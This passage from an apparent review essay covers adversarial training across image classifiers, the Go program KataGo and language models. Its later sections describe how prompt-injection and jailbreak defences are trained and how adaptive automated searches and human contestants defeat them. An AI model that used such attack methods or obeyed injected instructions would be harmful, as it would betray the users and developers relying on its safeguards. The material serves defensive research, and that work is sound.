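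Suppose training starts from w = (1, 1) and each step adds a tenth of the attacked point to the weights, a simplified version of how such models really learn. If the developer trains on the recorded attack, every step adds (0.02, −0.08). After nine steps the weights are (1.18, 0.28), which happen to withstand every allowed shift. But the score on the recorded point keeps improving as the second weight falls, so training continues, and after 25 steps the weights are (1.5, −1), with a worst-case score of −2.5. If the developer instead recomputes the attack at every step, the first 13 steps are the same and leave the second weight just below zero. The worst attack then becomes (0.2, 2.8), so the next step raises that weight. After that, the second weight stays near zero while the first grows, so the weights get closer to the proportions of (1, 0).

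### Single-step attacks

With two coordinates, the attacker needed shifts almost as large as the numbers themselves. A picture has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and a tiny shift in each can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to explain why classifiers are so easy to fool, and derived the same ‖w‖₁ penalty for a linear model. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the black-to-white range, in whichever direction made a mistake more likely, the error rate rose to 99 per cent.

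A neural network has no such simple formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues used its gradient, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel and how steeply the loss rises. They computed the gradient once and moved every pixel by the full allowed amount in that direction. This single-step attack is exact for a linear classifier and a rough approximation for a network. It takes little enough computation to repeat throughout training, so they kept recomputing it against the current model. On handwritten digits, the error rate under the attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

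Training on random noise was almost no use against an attack aimed at the model, even though the noise varied. A network trained on digits with the full allowed amount randomly added or subtracted at each pixel still got 86.2 per cent of the attacked digits wrong. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so a network can see a great many of them without meeting anything like the one combination that would fool it.

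### Attacks borrowed from other models

Recomputing a weak attack is not enough to test a defence. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier trained on single-step attacks using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under the single-step attack, it made errors on 26.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 69.6 per cent for an ordinary version. Attacks computed on a completely different network fooled it 36.3 per cent of the time, although an attack computed on the model itself should be stronger. When the researchers changed each picture slightly at random before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8 per cent.

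The classifier had lowered its training loss without becoming robust. Its loss had developed sharp bends right around each picture, so the gradient there pointed in a poor direction and the single-step attack did little damage. The defence seemed to improve because the attack had weakened, much as a judo student might get better at a form because her partner had gradually stopped pushing.

To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues alternated attacks on the current model with attacks precomputed on other networks, which the model in training cannot weaken. They then tested the model against attacks from networks not used in training and recorded the highest error rate that any of them caused. For the larger of their two architectures, this rate fell from 34.5 to 27.0 per cent, only about seven points above an ordinary network's error rate on clean pictures. The model also came first among 70 entries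 in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers had to submit their attacks without access to the defences.

This is good evidence that recorded attacks can prepare a model for new ones if the new attacker is about as strong as the old ones and cannot compute attacks on the model itself. The new training brought no real improvement against the nudge-first attack when it was computed on the model itself. Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to how a defence handles particular attacks. In the final round of the competition, the winning defence was right on 95.3 per cent of attacked pictures overall but on only 11.8 per cent under some of the attacks.

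*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) comes close to directly comparing the two objectives. One defence it examines adds strong attacks computed on a first model to the training set, then trains a second model on that set and on fresh single-step attacks. The second model kept 16 per cent accuracy under a strong attack computed on it. Min-max training, which recomputes the attacks as the model changes, kept over 70 per cent with the same limit on changes to each pixel. The two defences came from different teams and differed in other ways, so recomputing may not account for the whole gap.

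### Attacks optimised inside training

Mądry and colleagues made the training attack much stronger. Their method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the allowed limits. It then repeatedly computes the gradient, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, and brings back any pixel that has gone outside the limits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, they ran seven rounds of this on every picture each time it came up in training, and let each pixel change by up to 8 levels out of 255.

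The resulting network correctly classified 45.8 per cent of pictures under a 20-step attack and 87.3 per cent of unaltered ones, compared with 95.2 per cent of unaltered pictures for an ordinary network of the same design. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.3 per cent. Networks trained on single-step attacks with the same generous limits had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

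The guarantee depends on finding the worst change, and seven steps of hill-climbing could easily miss it. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attacks ended in many different places but at almost the same loss, with no extreme outliers. That is encouraging, though they acknowledge that a much worse change could still exist where gradients don't lead.

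Min-max training also needs a bigger model than ordinary training. A very small network trained with min-max gave every picture the same label, even though ordinary training could turn the same network into an accurate classifier.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves attackers without a useful gradient but leaves the successful attacks in place. Suppose the developer of the two-weight classifier keeps the fragile weights (1, 1) but shows outsiders only the answer, "positive" or "negative", not the score. An attacker who nudges x = (2, 1) slightly in any direction sees no change in the answer, so he has no gradient to follow. The point (0.2, −0.8) still fools the classifier.

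Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masking the gradient. Some rounded pixel values or compressed the picture, which turns a smooth slope into flat steps. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed from one run to the next. To get past the flat steps, the researchers ran the defence as designed but used a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. To get past the randomness, they averaged over many runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The defence by Mądry and colleagues, one of the two that didn't rely on masking, still had 47 per cent accuracy under attack.

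One of the broken defences had included adversarial training. It converted each pixel into a row of ones and zeros and trained on an attack designed for that format, and its developers reported 80 per cent accuracy. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 30 per cent, well below what Mądry's method achieved without the conversion. The model had trained on recomputed attacks, but the conversion had made those attacks weak. The original results included a warning sign, because attacks copied from another model had cut accuracy to 67 per cent, doing more damage than the attack with full access.

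Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences, even though their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. When Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, adapted their attack to another new defence, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62 to 11 per cent. An earlier version of that evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. JPEG compression, one of the defences that failed in 2018, failed again in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests AI agents that take in pages as images. With compression, accuracy was 40.0 per cent against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3 per cent against one who did. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found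 the same pattern in defences for language models.

### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Min-max training has improved steadily since 2017 and is still the most dependable defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best listed CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28 per cent of images correctly under attack, with the same 8-level limit that Mądry and colleagues used. The 30 listed ImageNet models average 46.69 per cent, even though the limit is half as large.

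Much of the improvement came from more data. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, reached by adding 50 million computer-generated pictures to the training data. In a smaller test, accuracy under attack rose from 56.85 per cent with only the original photographs to 73.77 per cent when nine-tenths of the training pictures were generated.

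These gains seem real, because accuracy no longer collapses under a stronger attack. The ImageNet classifiers measured in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) typically lose a few percentage points of accuracy when AutoAttack replaces 100 steps of projected gradient descent. One falls from 56.1 to 53.6 per cent, and another from 48.4 to 42.4 per cent.

Bunzel found that, on ordinary pictures with no attack, the robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or similar design. The two-weight example suggests one reason. The robust classifier ignores the second coordinate because an attacker can flip its sign, but that coordinate carries useful information when there is no attacker.

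Some of the remaining failures may come from the pictures rather than the model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that accuracy will level off short of 100 per cent however much computing power developers use. In its human trial, people also misclassified many of the attacked pictures that its best model got wrong. An 8-level change can apparently spoil a tiny photograph so badly that it no longer has a right answer. So 75 per cent understates how well the best models do. Even so, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of robustness "largely unsolved to this day". That seems fair, given that the task has only ten labels and a precisely defined attacker, and researchers have worked on it for a decade.

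### Protection ends at the edge of the allowed set

The guarantees of min-max training apply only to attacks within S, which the developer chooses. If the attacker in the two-weight example may shift each coordinate by 2.1 instead of 1.8, the robust classifier w = (1, 0) fails because its score drops to 2 − 2.1 = −0.1. Mądry and colleagues also saw accuracy on handwritten digits fall sharply just past the limit they had trained with.

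Changing the shape of S can be worse than changing its size. Suppose the attacker may now shift only one coordinate, but by up to 2.5. With w = (1, 0), lowering the first coordinate brings the score to −0.5, so the attack succeeds. With the original w = (1, 1), lowering either coordinate leaves a score of 0.5, so the attack fails. The classifier trained against the worst case under one rule therefore does worse under another rule than the original classifier.

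With real images, the rule usually limits how much any single pixel may change. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on such attacks gives limited protection against attackers bound by a different measure of distance, such as the total change across the picture. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) goes further, claiming that adversarially trained models resist only the types of attack they trained on, though it is promoting a rival defence. Some protection does carry over, as the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with a per-pixel limit also resisted fairly large changes measured across the whole picture.

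A developer can enlarge S to include several types of change, but only types they already know about. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) treats unknown attack types as a separate problem and proposes retraining the model as new ones are discovered. The model then faces recomputed attacks within each type, but the list of types is still based on what attackers have done so far.

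For images, limiting the attacker to small changes per pixel is a sensible starting point, because a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no comparable limit. Instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whatever the user typed to get them, so the set of allowed attacks would have to include every possible input.

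## Go programs trained on known attacks and then against a learning opponent

An attack on a program that plays the board game Go is any legal way of playing that beats it, so nobody has to decide which attacks count. Black and White take turns placing a stone on a grid of 19 by 19 lines or passing. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

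Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it should be an easy game in which to build a robust program. The best programs already play far better than any human. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a program that nobody can exploit need not be weaker in ordinary play, whereas robust image classifiers lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures. The study could also start from a known weakness that people understand well enough to explain to a beginner.

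### The cyclic attack

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, the number of times KataGo follows a possible continuation forward before it chooses a move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, with only 64 visits per move, its December 2023 network is stronger than any human. All visit counts below are the defender's. The trained attackers used 600 visits.

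Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo by playing it against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its parameters. It began with random moves and met stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move and 72 per cent when it used 10 million.

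The attacker used what is now called the cyclic attack. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, which has few empty points next to it and no way out. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the whole ring.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, someone who has played for only a few months might find the saving moves. The attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats everyone else. People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, played 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, and *Human games* lists 14 wins for him.

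### Practice from hand-written positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. He started about 0.08 per cent of its practice games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way, and KataGo played both sides from there. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The exercise resembles nokori-ai, an old jujutsu practice in which partners begin with scripted moves and then continue freely.

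The original attacker's win rate fell to 0 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training, this time against the defended program. Its win rate recovered to 92 per cent with only a slight variant of the old strategy, for 8 per cent of the computing work that had gone into the defended program. They give no visit count with those two win rates, but they do for the individual attackers:

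| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned again | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
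| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The defended networks do better than the undefended one, but further practice between May 2023 and May 2024 brought no steady improvement. The attackers in these rows had different amounts of training, so the numbers don't show that KataGo got worse.

Wu's response to the December 2023 results clearly shows the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. In February 2024 he added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, that cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then fine-tuned an older cyclic attacker against the May network. It learned to build a bigger, more oblong ring and won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, about a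 thousand times the search that the similar December network needed to outplay humans. *Positional adversarial training* follows one of these games move by move. KataGo completed the ring at move 198, which made its loss inevitable, and the capture came at move 233.

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo offers the attacker two stones for no good reason, in a position where it would normally take one back. But Go's "superko" rule, which bans repeating an earlier board position, forbids the recapture here, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. The researchers found this attack by starting from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to build rings, because they wanted it to explore.

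Wu offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work. He estimates that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, and says shapes like the one in the gift attack are usually harmless. When he switched the rule in these positions, the network's predictions didn't change. The network had received the rule as an input in every training game, but had apparently learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search tends to reveal it, and the attack becomes much less effective beyond about 1,024 visits.

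### Nine rounds against a learning attacker

Hand-written positions can only contain attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to keep producing new attacks until none were left. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender first trained by playing 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well. The researchers then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it. This is a slow form of co-training because the two sides take turns learning.

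Each defender soon beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits it usually beat all the earlier attackers too, probably because the old games were still in its training data. But it seldom won every game, even though its opponents played badly apart from their one trick. With only 4 visits, the defenders remained easy to beat.

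After the ninth defender finished training, the researchers trained a ninth attacker against it. This attacker won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. No defender trained against this attacker, so a tenth round might well have stopped it.

An attacker from outside the sequence is a fairer test of what the defender had learned. The researchers trained two, neither of which had met the first eight defenders. One started from the same early version as the gift attacker and took less than 5 per cent as much computing work as the defender. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The other started from the finished cyclic attacker and won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. Both found new forms of the cyclic attack. The second also passes on its first few turns, and in one game it placed no stone until move 9. *Iterated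 adversarial training*, another page on the project's site, offers a couple of guesses about why passing helps, but nobody really knows.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are encouraging, but they don't show that the ninth defender is safe when it searches deeply. The ninth attacker beat it in 42 per cent of games at sixteen times that many visits. Progress in training an attacker is also hard to predict. The original attacker improved little for a few hundred days of processor time, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. The two outsiders had stopped improving when the researchers ended their training, and it's impossible to tell whether they would have improved again with more.

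The sparring was also weaker than nine rounds might suggest. From the fifth round on, the researchers often lacked the resources to train the attacker until it could beat a defender that searched a lot. The attackers of the sixth and eighth rounds never trained against more than 16 visits, and they won few games against defenders that used more. The ninth attacker beat every earlier defender, even at 4,096 visits, so the middle attackers had probably got stuck refining a poor version of the attack. The defenders that followed them therefore trained against weak opponents, and the researchers doubt that those defenders learned much from it. The experiment shows that nine rounds of this kind weren't enough, but it leaves open whether many more rounds against strong attackers would be.

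### Sparring with one family of opponents

Each attacker in the nine rounds developed from the previous one, and all nine used the cyclic attack. They differed mostly in the group inside the ring. In the second round it was very large, and from the fourth to the sixth it was small and sat on the edge of the attacker's own territory. By the end of the ninth it was a neat diamond. Each time the defender learned to handle the current version, a moderately different one beat it.

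Wu thinks it matters little which version an attacker finds. Rings can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and racing against an outside group or not. These features combine in an enormous number of ways, and KataGo misjudges many of the resulting positions because rings rarely come up when it plays against itself. An attacker that finds one such mistake can win by repeating it and has little reason to look for others. In each round the defender therefore faced an opponent that repeated a single trick, so the nine rounds were more like nine successive drills than randori with nine different people.

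The practice helped somewhat against unfamiliar attackers. A longer version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), matched attackers with defenders they had not trained against. The cyclic attacker that had beaten KataGo's December 2023 network varied its play but did not adapt to these defenders. It won only 5 per cent of games against the ninth defender, apparently at 256 visits. Defenders got steadily better against this attacker over the first four rounds, without training against it, and then stopped improving.

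The December 2023 network, which had trained from hand-written positions, had mixed results against attackers it had not trained against. At 256 visits it lost only 4 per cent of games to the first of the two outside attackers but 66 per cent to the ninth attacker, which still won 36 per cent at 4,096 visits. The two defenders faced different unfamiliar attackers, and attacks made up 18 per cent of one defender's practice games and well under 1 per cent of the other's, so these results don't show that sparring prepares a program for unfamiliar attackers better than set positions do. A fair comparison would have to give both defenders the same amount of practice.

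Training against more varied opponents may help. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared ways of training programs for a card game, which differed in how often a program played a set of fixed, dissimilar opponents instead of earlier copies of itself. Programs that played the fixed opponents in nearly 60 per cent of their late training games did best against all four outsiders: a random player, a hand-written bot and two language models. Yet they came near the bottom of a tournament among the trained programs, so their skill against outsiders did not carry over to play against similar programs. However, none of the outsiders was adapting to the programs' weaknesses. For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of strategies, but they did not try it.

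### Why people find the variants easy

A person can deal with all of these rings in the same way, by capturing the group inside before the opponent captures the ring. The shape of the inner group hardly matters. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can do this almost every time, and that someone who knows how to beat one cyclic attack almost certainly knows how to beat them all.

KataGo seems to have learned something narrower. It handles similar races between groups very well in ordinary positions, which it has practised extensively in self-play, but that skill doesn't extend reliably to rings. Training on one ring then improves its play against similar rings without teaching it the general rule. The two-weight classifier also learned to answer the recorded attack correctly, but it became easier to fool in another direction, whereas KataGo became somewhat harder to beat.

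People may look more robust in this comparison than they are. The researchers found these attacks by searching for KataGo's mistakes, then asked whether a person would make the same ones. Nobody has trained an attacker for months against a frozen copy of a Go professional, and such an attacker might find equally serious mistakes.

Some variants are harder than others for a person to carry out. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded by making the decisive threat look like a natural move with another purpose. With the larger ring, he beat the same network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He managed the gift attack at 1 visit but failed at 256 and 512.

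### Replacing the network

The cyclic attack also beats other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, so the weakness probably comes from something they share. One possible cause was the convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. It might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule could fail when the group closes into a large ring. A vision transformer instead lets distant parts of the board influence each other directly.

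Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, which amateurs can beat, still won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits with no further training. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

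They also tested the transformer on a single position on an 11 by 11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave white a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone, which broke the ring, the estimate for white correctly fell to 1.7 per cent. The ring therefore caused the error, even on a board small enough that the program should easily process the whole board at once. At 2,048 visits the program evaluated the original position correctly too.

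This rules out convolution as the whole explanation, though a much deeper transformer or another design might still do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

The researchers' leading remaining explanation is self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may have no reason to build a ring or learn how to respond to one. One game against a professional fits this explanation. The transformer lost after misplaying the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which Wu fixed by adding positions from the opening to the training games. A fixed drill was enough there, presumably because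 a corner opening has far fewer variations than a ring and no opponent was searching for new ones. But nobody has trained an otherwise identical program without self-play, so the explanation remains a guess.

### What attack and defence cost

Training the defender against a fixed attacker took far less computing than training new attackers. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defender learned to beat the previous attacker in 8 GPU-days, and training the next attacker then took 1,195.

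This is consistent with the finding that an attacker can win with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, because that percentage counts everything that went into the defended program. The ninth defender took 28,296 GPU-days in total, of which 21,681 went into the 2022 network before the defence began. The outside attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days. That is about five times as much as the defender's own fine-tuning, but only a fifth as much as the whole defence once the attackers it trained against are counted. The larger-ring attacker that beat the May 2024 network took more, 3,671 GPU-days in all, but only 293 of them were new fine-tuning, because the researchers already had a cyclic attacker to start from.

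The defences did make attacks harder, particularly on a program that searches deeply. The original attacker quickly learned to beat the undefended network at high visit counts, while neither outside attacker did so against the ninth defender. The ninth defender was slightly weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 per cent of its games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, although both were still far above human level.

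Tseng and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because stopping a fixed attack takes few resources. If attacks were easier to generate, a developer could train against many more of them and perhaps cover the weak spots that matter. Alternatively, a developer could find a training method that learns more from each attack, so that a program could learn to handle all rings from a few examples. Their results give more reason to work on the second approach, since KataGo had already trained against many kinds of ring and kept losing to new ones.

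No later study appears to have tested either idea on KataGo. In May 2024, its developers began releasing a larger and stronger kind of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software would have needed substantial changes. It is not known whether the cyclic attack still works on those networks, but the evidence so far suggests it may well.

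## Language-model defences under recorded and adaptive attacks

New attacks on the retrained KataGo took a great deal of computing to find. But language models trained to resist attacks have often failed after a few dozen attempts, even when they stopped nearly every attack in a recorded collection. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign are well-known defences of this kind, and their developers described the training data in detail.

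### What the models practise on

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) defends against prompt injection by giving a language model two separate inputs, one for the developer's instructions and one for data, such as a job applicant's CV. Reserved markers separate the two, and a filter deletes any copies of them from the data so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. To teach the model to obey only the instructions input, the researchers started with an ordinary training set, in which each example has an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added a stray instruction, borrowed from another example, to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they put a fake answer before the stray instruction, as though the original task were finished. They trained the model to carry out the original instruction and ignore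 any stray one.

Chen and colleagues tested the defended models by counting how often an injection made them print a particular word. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96 per cent of the time on the undefended models, but at most 2 per cent of the time on the defended ones. Two automated attacks did better. The first uses a second language model to write an injection for each task. The defence cut this attack's success rate from 97 to 9 per cent on a Llama model, but only from 100 to 36 per cent on a Mistral model. The second attack uses the defended model's gradient to choose the text, and still succeeded 58 per cent of the time on the Llama model and 56 per cent on the Mistral model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training injections were too generic, since they were unrelated to the task, whereas the automated attacks fitted each injection to its task.

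Meta SecAlign keeps the separate inputs but also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, had the undefended model answer each user's request with no injection present, and then answer the injected request by itself. The first answer, a, is the one to prefer, and the second, b, is the one to avoid. For each example, training reduces the loss

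−log σ( β [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

Here π(a) is the probability the model in training assigns to answer a after reading the input containing the injection, and π₀(a) is the probability the original model assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so the square bracket is zero. If training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the bracket rises to log 4 and the loss falls. The injected input stays the same however the model changes, as in the fixed-attack objective for image classifiers.

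An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the data during training. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in many agent tasks is the user's own request. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office, travel and banking tasks while reading material that an attacker may have altered. The model completed 15.5 per cent of the ordinary tasks when every training injection was at the end, and 84.5 per cent when about half were moved to the beginning.

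The finished 70-billion-parameter model cut attack success on AgentDojo's recorded injections from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent. On a different benchmark, a gradient attack still succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time, down from 98.1 per cent before the training.

Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, works differently because its training data does not have to include any attacks. For *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected harmful answers, ordinary conversations and proper refusals. For models that already refuse harmful requests, they removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The training changes the lists for harmful answers until they are at right angles to the original model's, and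 keeps the lists for ordinary conversations close to the original. If a jailbreak then gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the answer should turn into a refusal or nonsense.

Zou and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, average attack success fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent. Several of the attacks searched for weaknesses in the defended model, so this was a harder test than replaying old jailbreaks. But a month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a slightly changed version of one of those attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time. That attack alters the numbers the model converts its input into, which nobody can do by typing into a chatbot, and Zou and colleagues had already called it unrealistically strong. Schwinn's result left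 open whether an attacker limited to ordinary text could do as well.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested these three defences and nine others. They released the results in October 2025 and published them in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Three of the nine add protective wording to the model's instructions, four are filters that look for attacks, and two rely on a test whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

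The automated attackers all worked in a loop, proposing inputs, scoring the model's responses and revising the most promising attempts. In one version, the attacker was a language model without safety training that learned from its scores. In another, a search program had a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each attack goal. The researchers used whichever method they expected to work best against each defence.

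Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2 per cent of the time with AgentDojo's recorded attacks and 96 per cent of the time under the search. Circuit Breakers failed on 100 per cent of the HarmBench goals, and StruQ failed in every case tested. For two of the defences that add protective wording, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. Three of the four filters let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71 per cent. MELON, one of the defences with a secret test, failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95 per cent of the time against one who knew exactly how it worked.

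These percentages don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally kept the benchmark that each defence's developers had used. Making StruQ print a chosen word is a different achievement from making an agent send somebody's files to a stranger. The results on AgentDojo are easier to compare, because the researchers ran the same 80 cases on several models:

| Model | Added defence | Success of recorded attack | Success of search | Median queries, successful searches |
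|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

Meta SecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B after the extra training, so the top two rows compare the same model before and after it. The training stopped most of the recorded attacks. It also slowed the search but barely reduced its eventual success rate. If the search had stopped after 37 queries, it would have beaten Meta SecAlign in only about 48 per cent of cases, and the defence would have looked much stronger.

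With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the recorded attack every time, but the search beat it in three-quarters of cases. A developer who tested a new defence on GPT-5 Mini with that recorded attack would see a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. Nasr and colleagues conclude that protective wording adds no robustness, but their Spotlighting result doesn't fit this very well. With Spotlighting, which marks off the text that the model should trust, the search's success rate fell from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, and they note that the search's results vary a lot from run to run, so the difference may be partly luck.

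Nasr and colleagues think the three trained defences failed because their training data was fixed. They point to image classifiers, where only training on recomputed attacks has given meaningful protection. Their experiment can't settle whether the same is true of language models, because they did not test a model trained against an attacker as strong as theirs, and defences that involved no training failed about as often. Circuit Breakers is also a poor example of training on fixed attacks, since its training set held harmful answers, not recorded attacks. Data Sentinel, the other defence with a secret test, fits their explanation least well. Its developers trained it with a min-max objective to catch attackers who adapt, but the attacker still got past it every time. Perhaps the attacks in its training were too weak, as single-step attacks were for image classifiers.

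The headline comparison also changes two things at once. The recorded attack makes one attempt at each case, while the search makes up to 800 and adapts based on its failures. Some of the jump from 2 to 96 per cent may come from the extra attempts alone.

### Five hundred people and a search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which drew over 500 people. Contestants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant usually wouldn't see the assistant's reasoning or actions.

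The contest and the search program overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent of them. This is the right comparison for a developer who will face hundreds of attackers and loses if any of them gets through, but it doesn't show that a person is better at attacking than a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. The search also had only one run at each scenario, and the researchers think several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

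Most individual attempts failed. Depending on the model, between 0 and 2.4 per cent of submissions against MELON succeeded, compared with between 1.9 and 11.1 per cent without it. By this measure MELON looks useful on most of the models, but it failed to keep every attacker out, since 69 submissions worked. The rates per attempt are also hard to interpret, because they combine attempts by beginners and experts. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so some of the failures probably came from people trimming an attack that already worked.

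### Attackers with access to the model's internals

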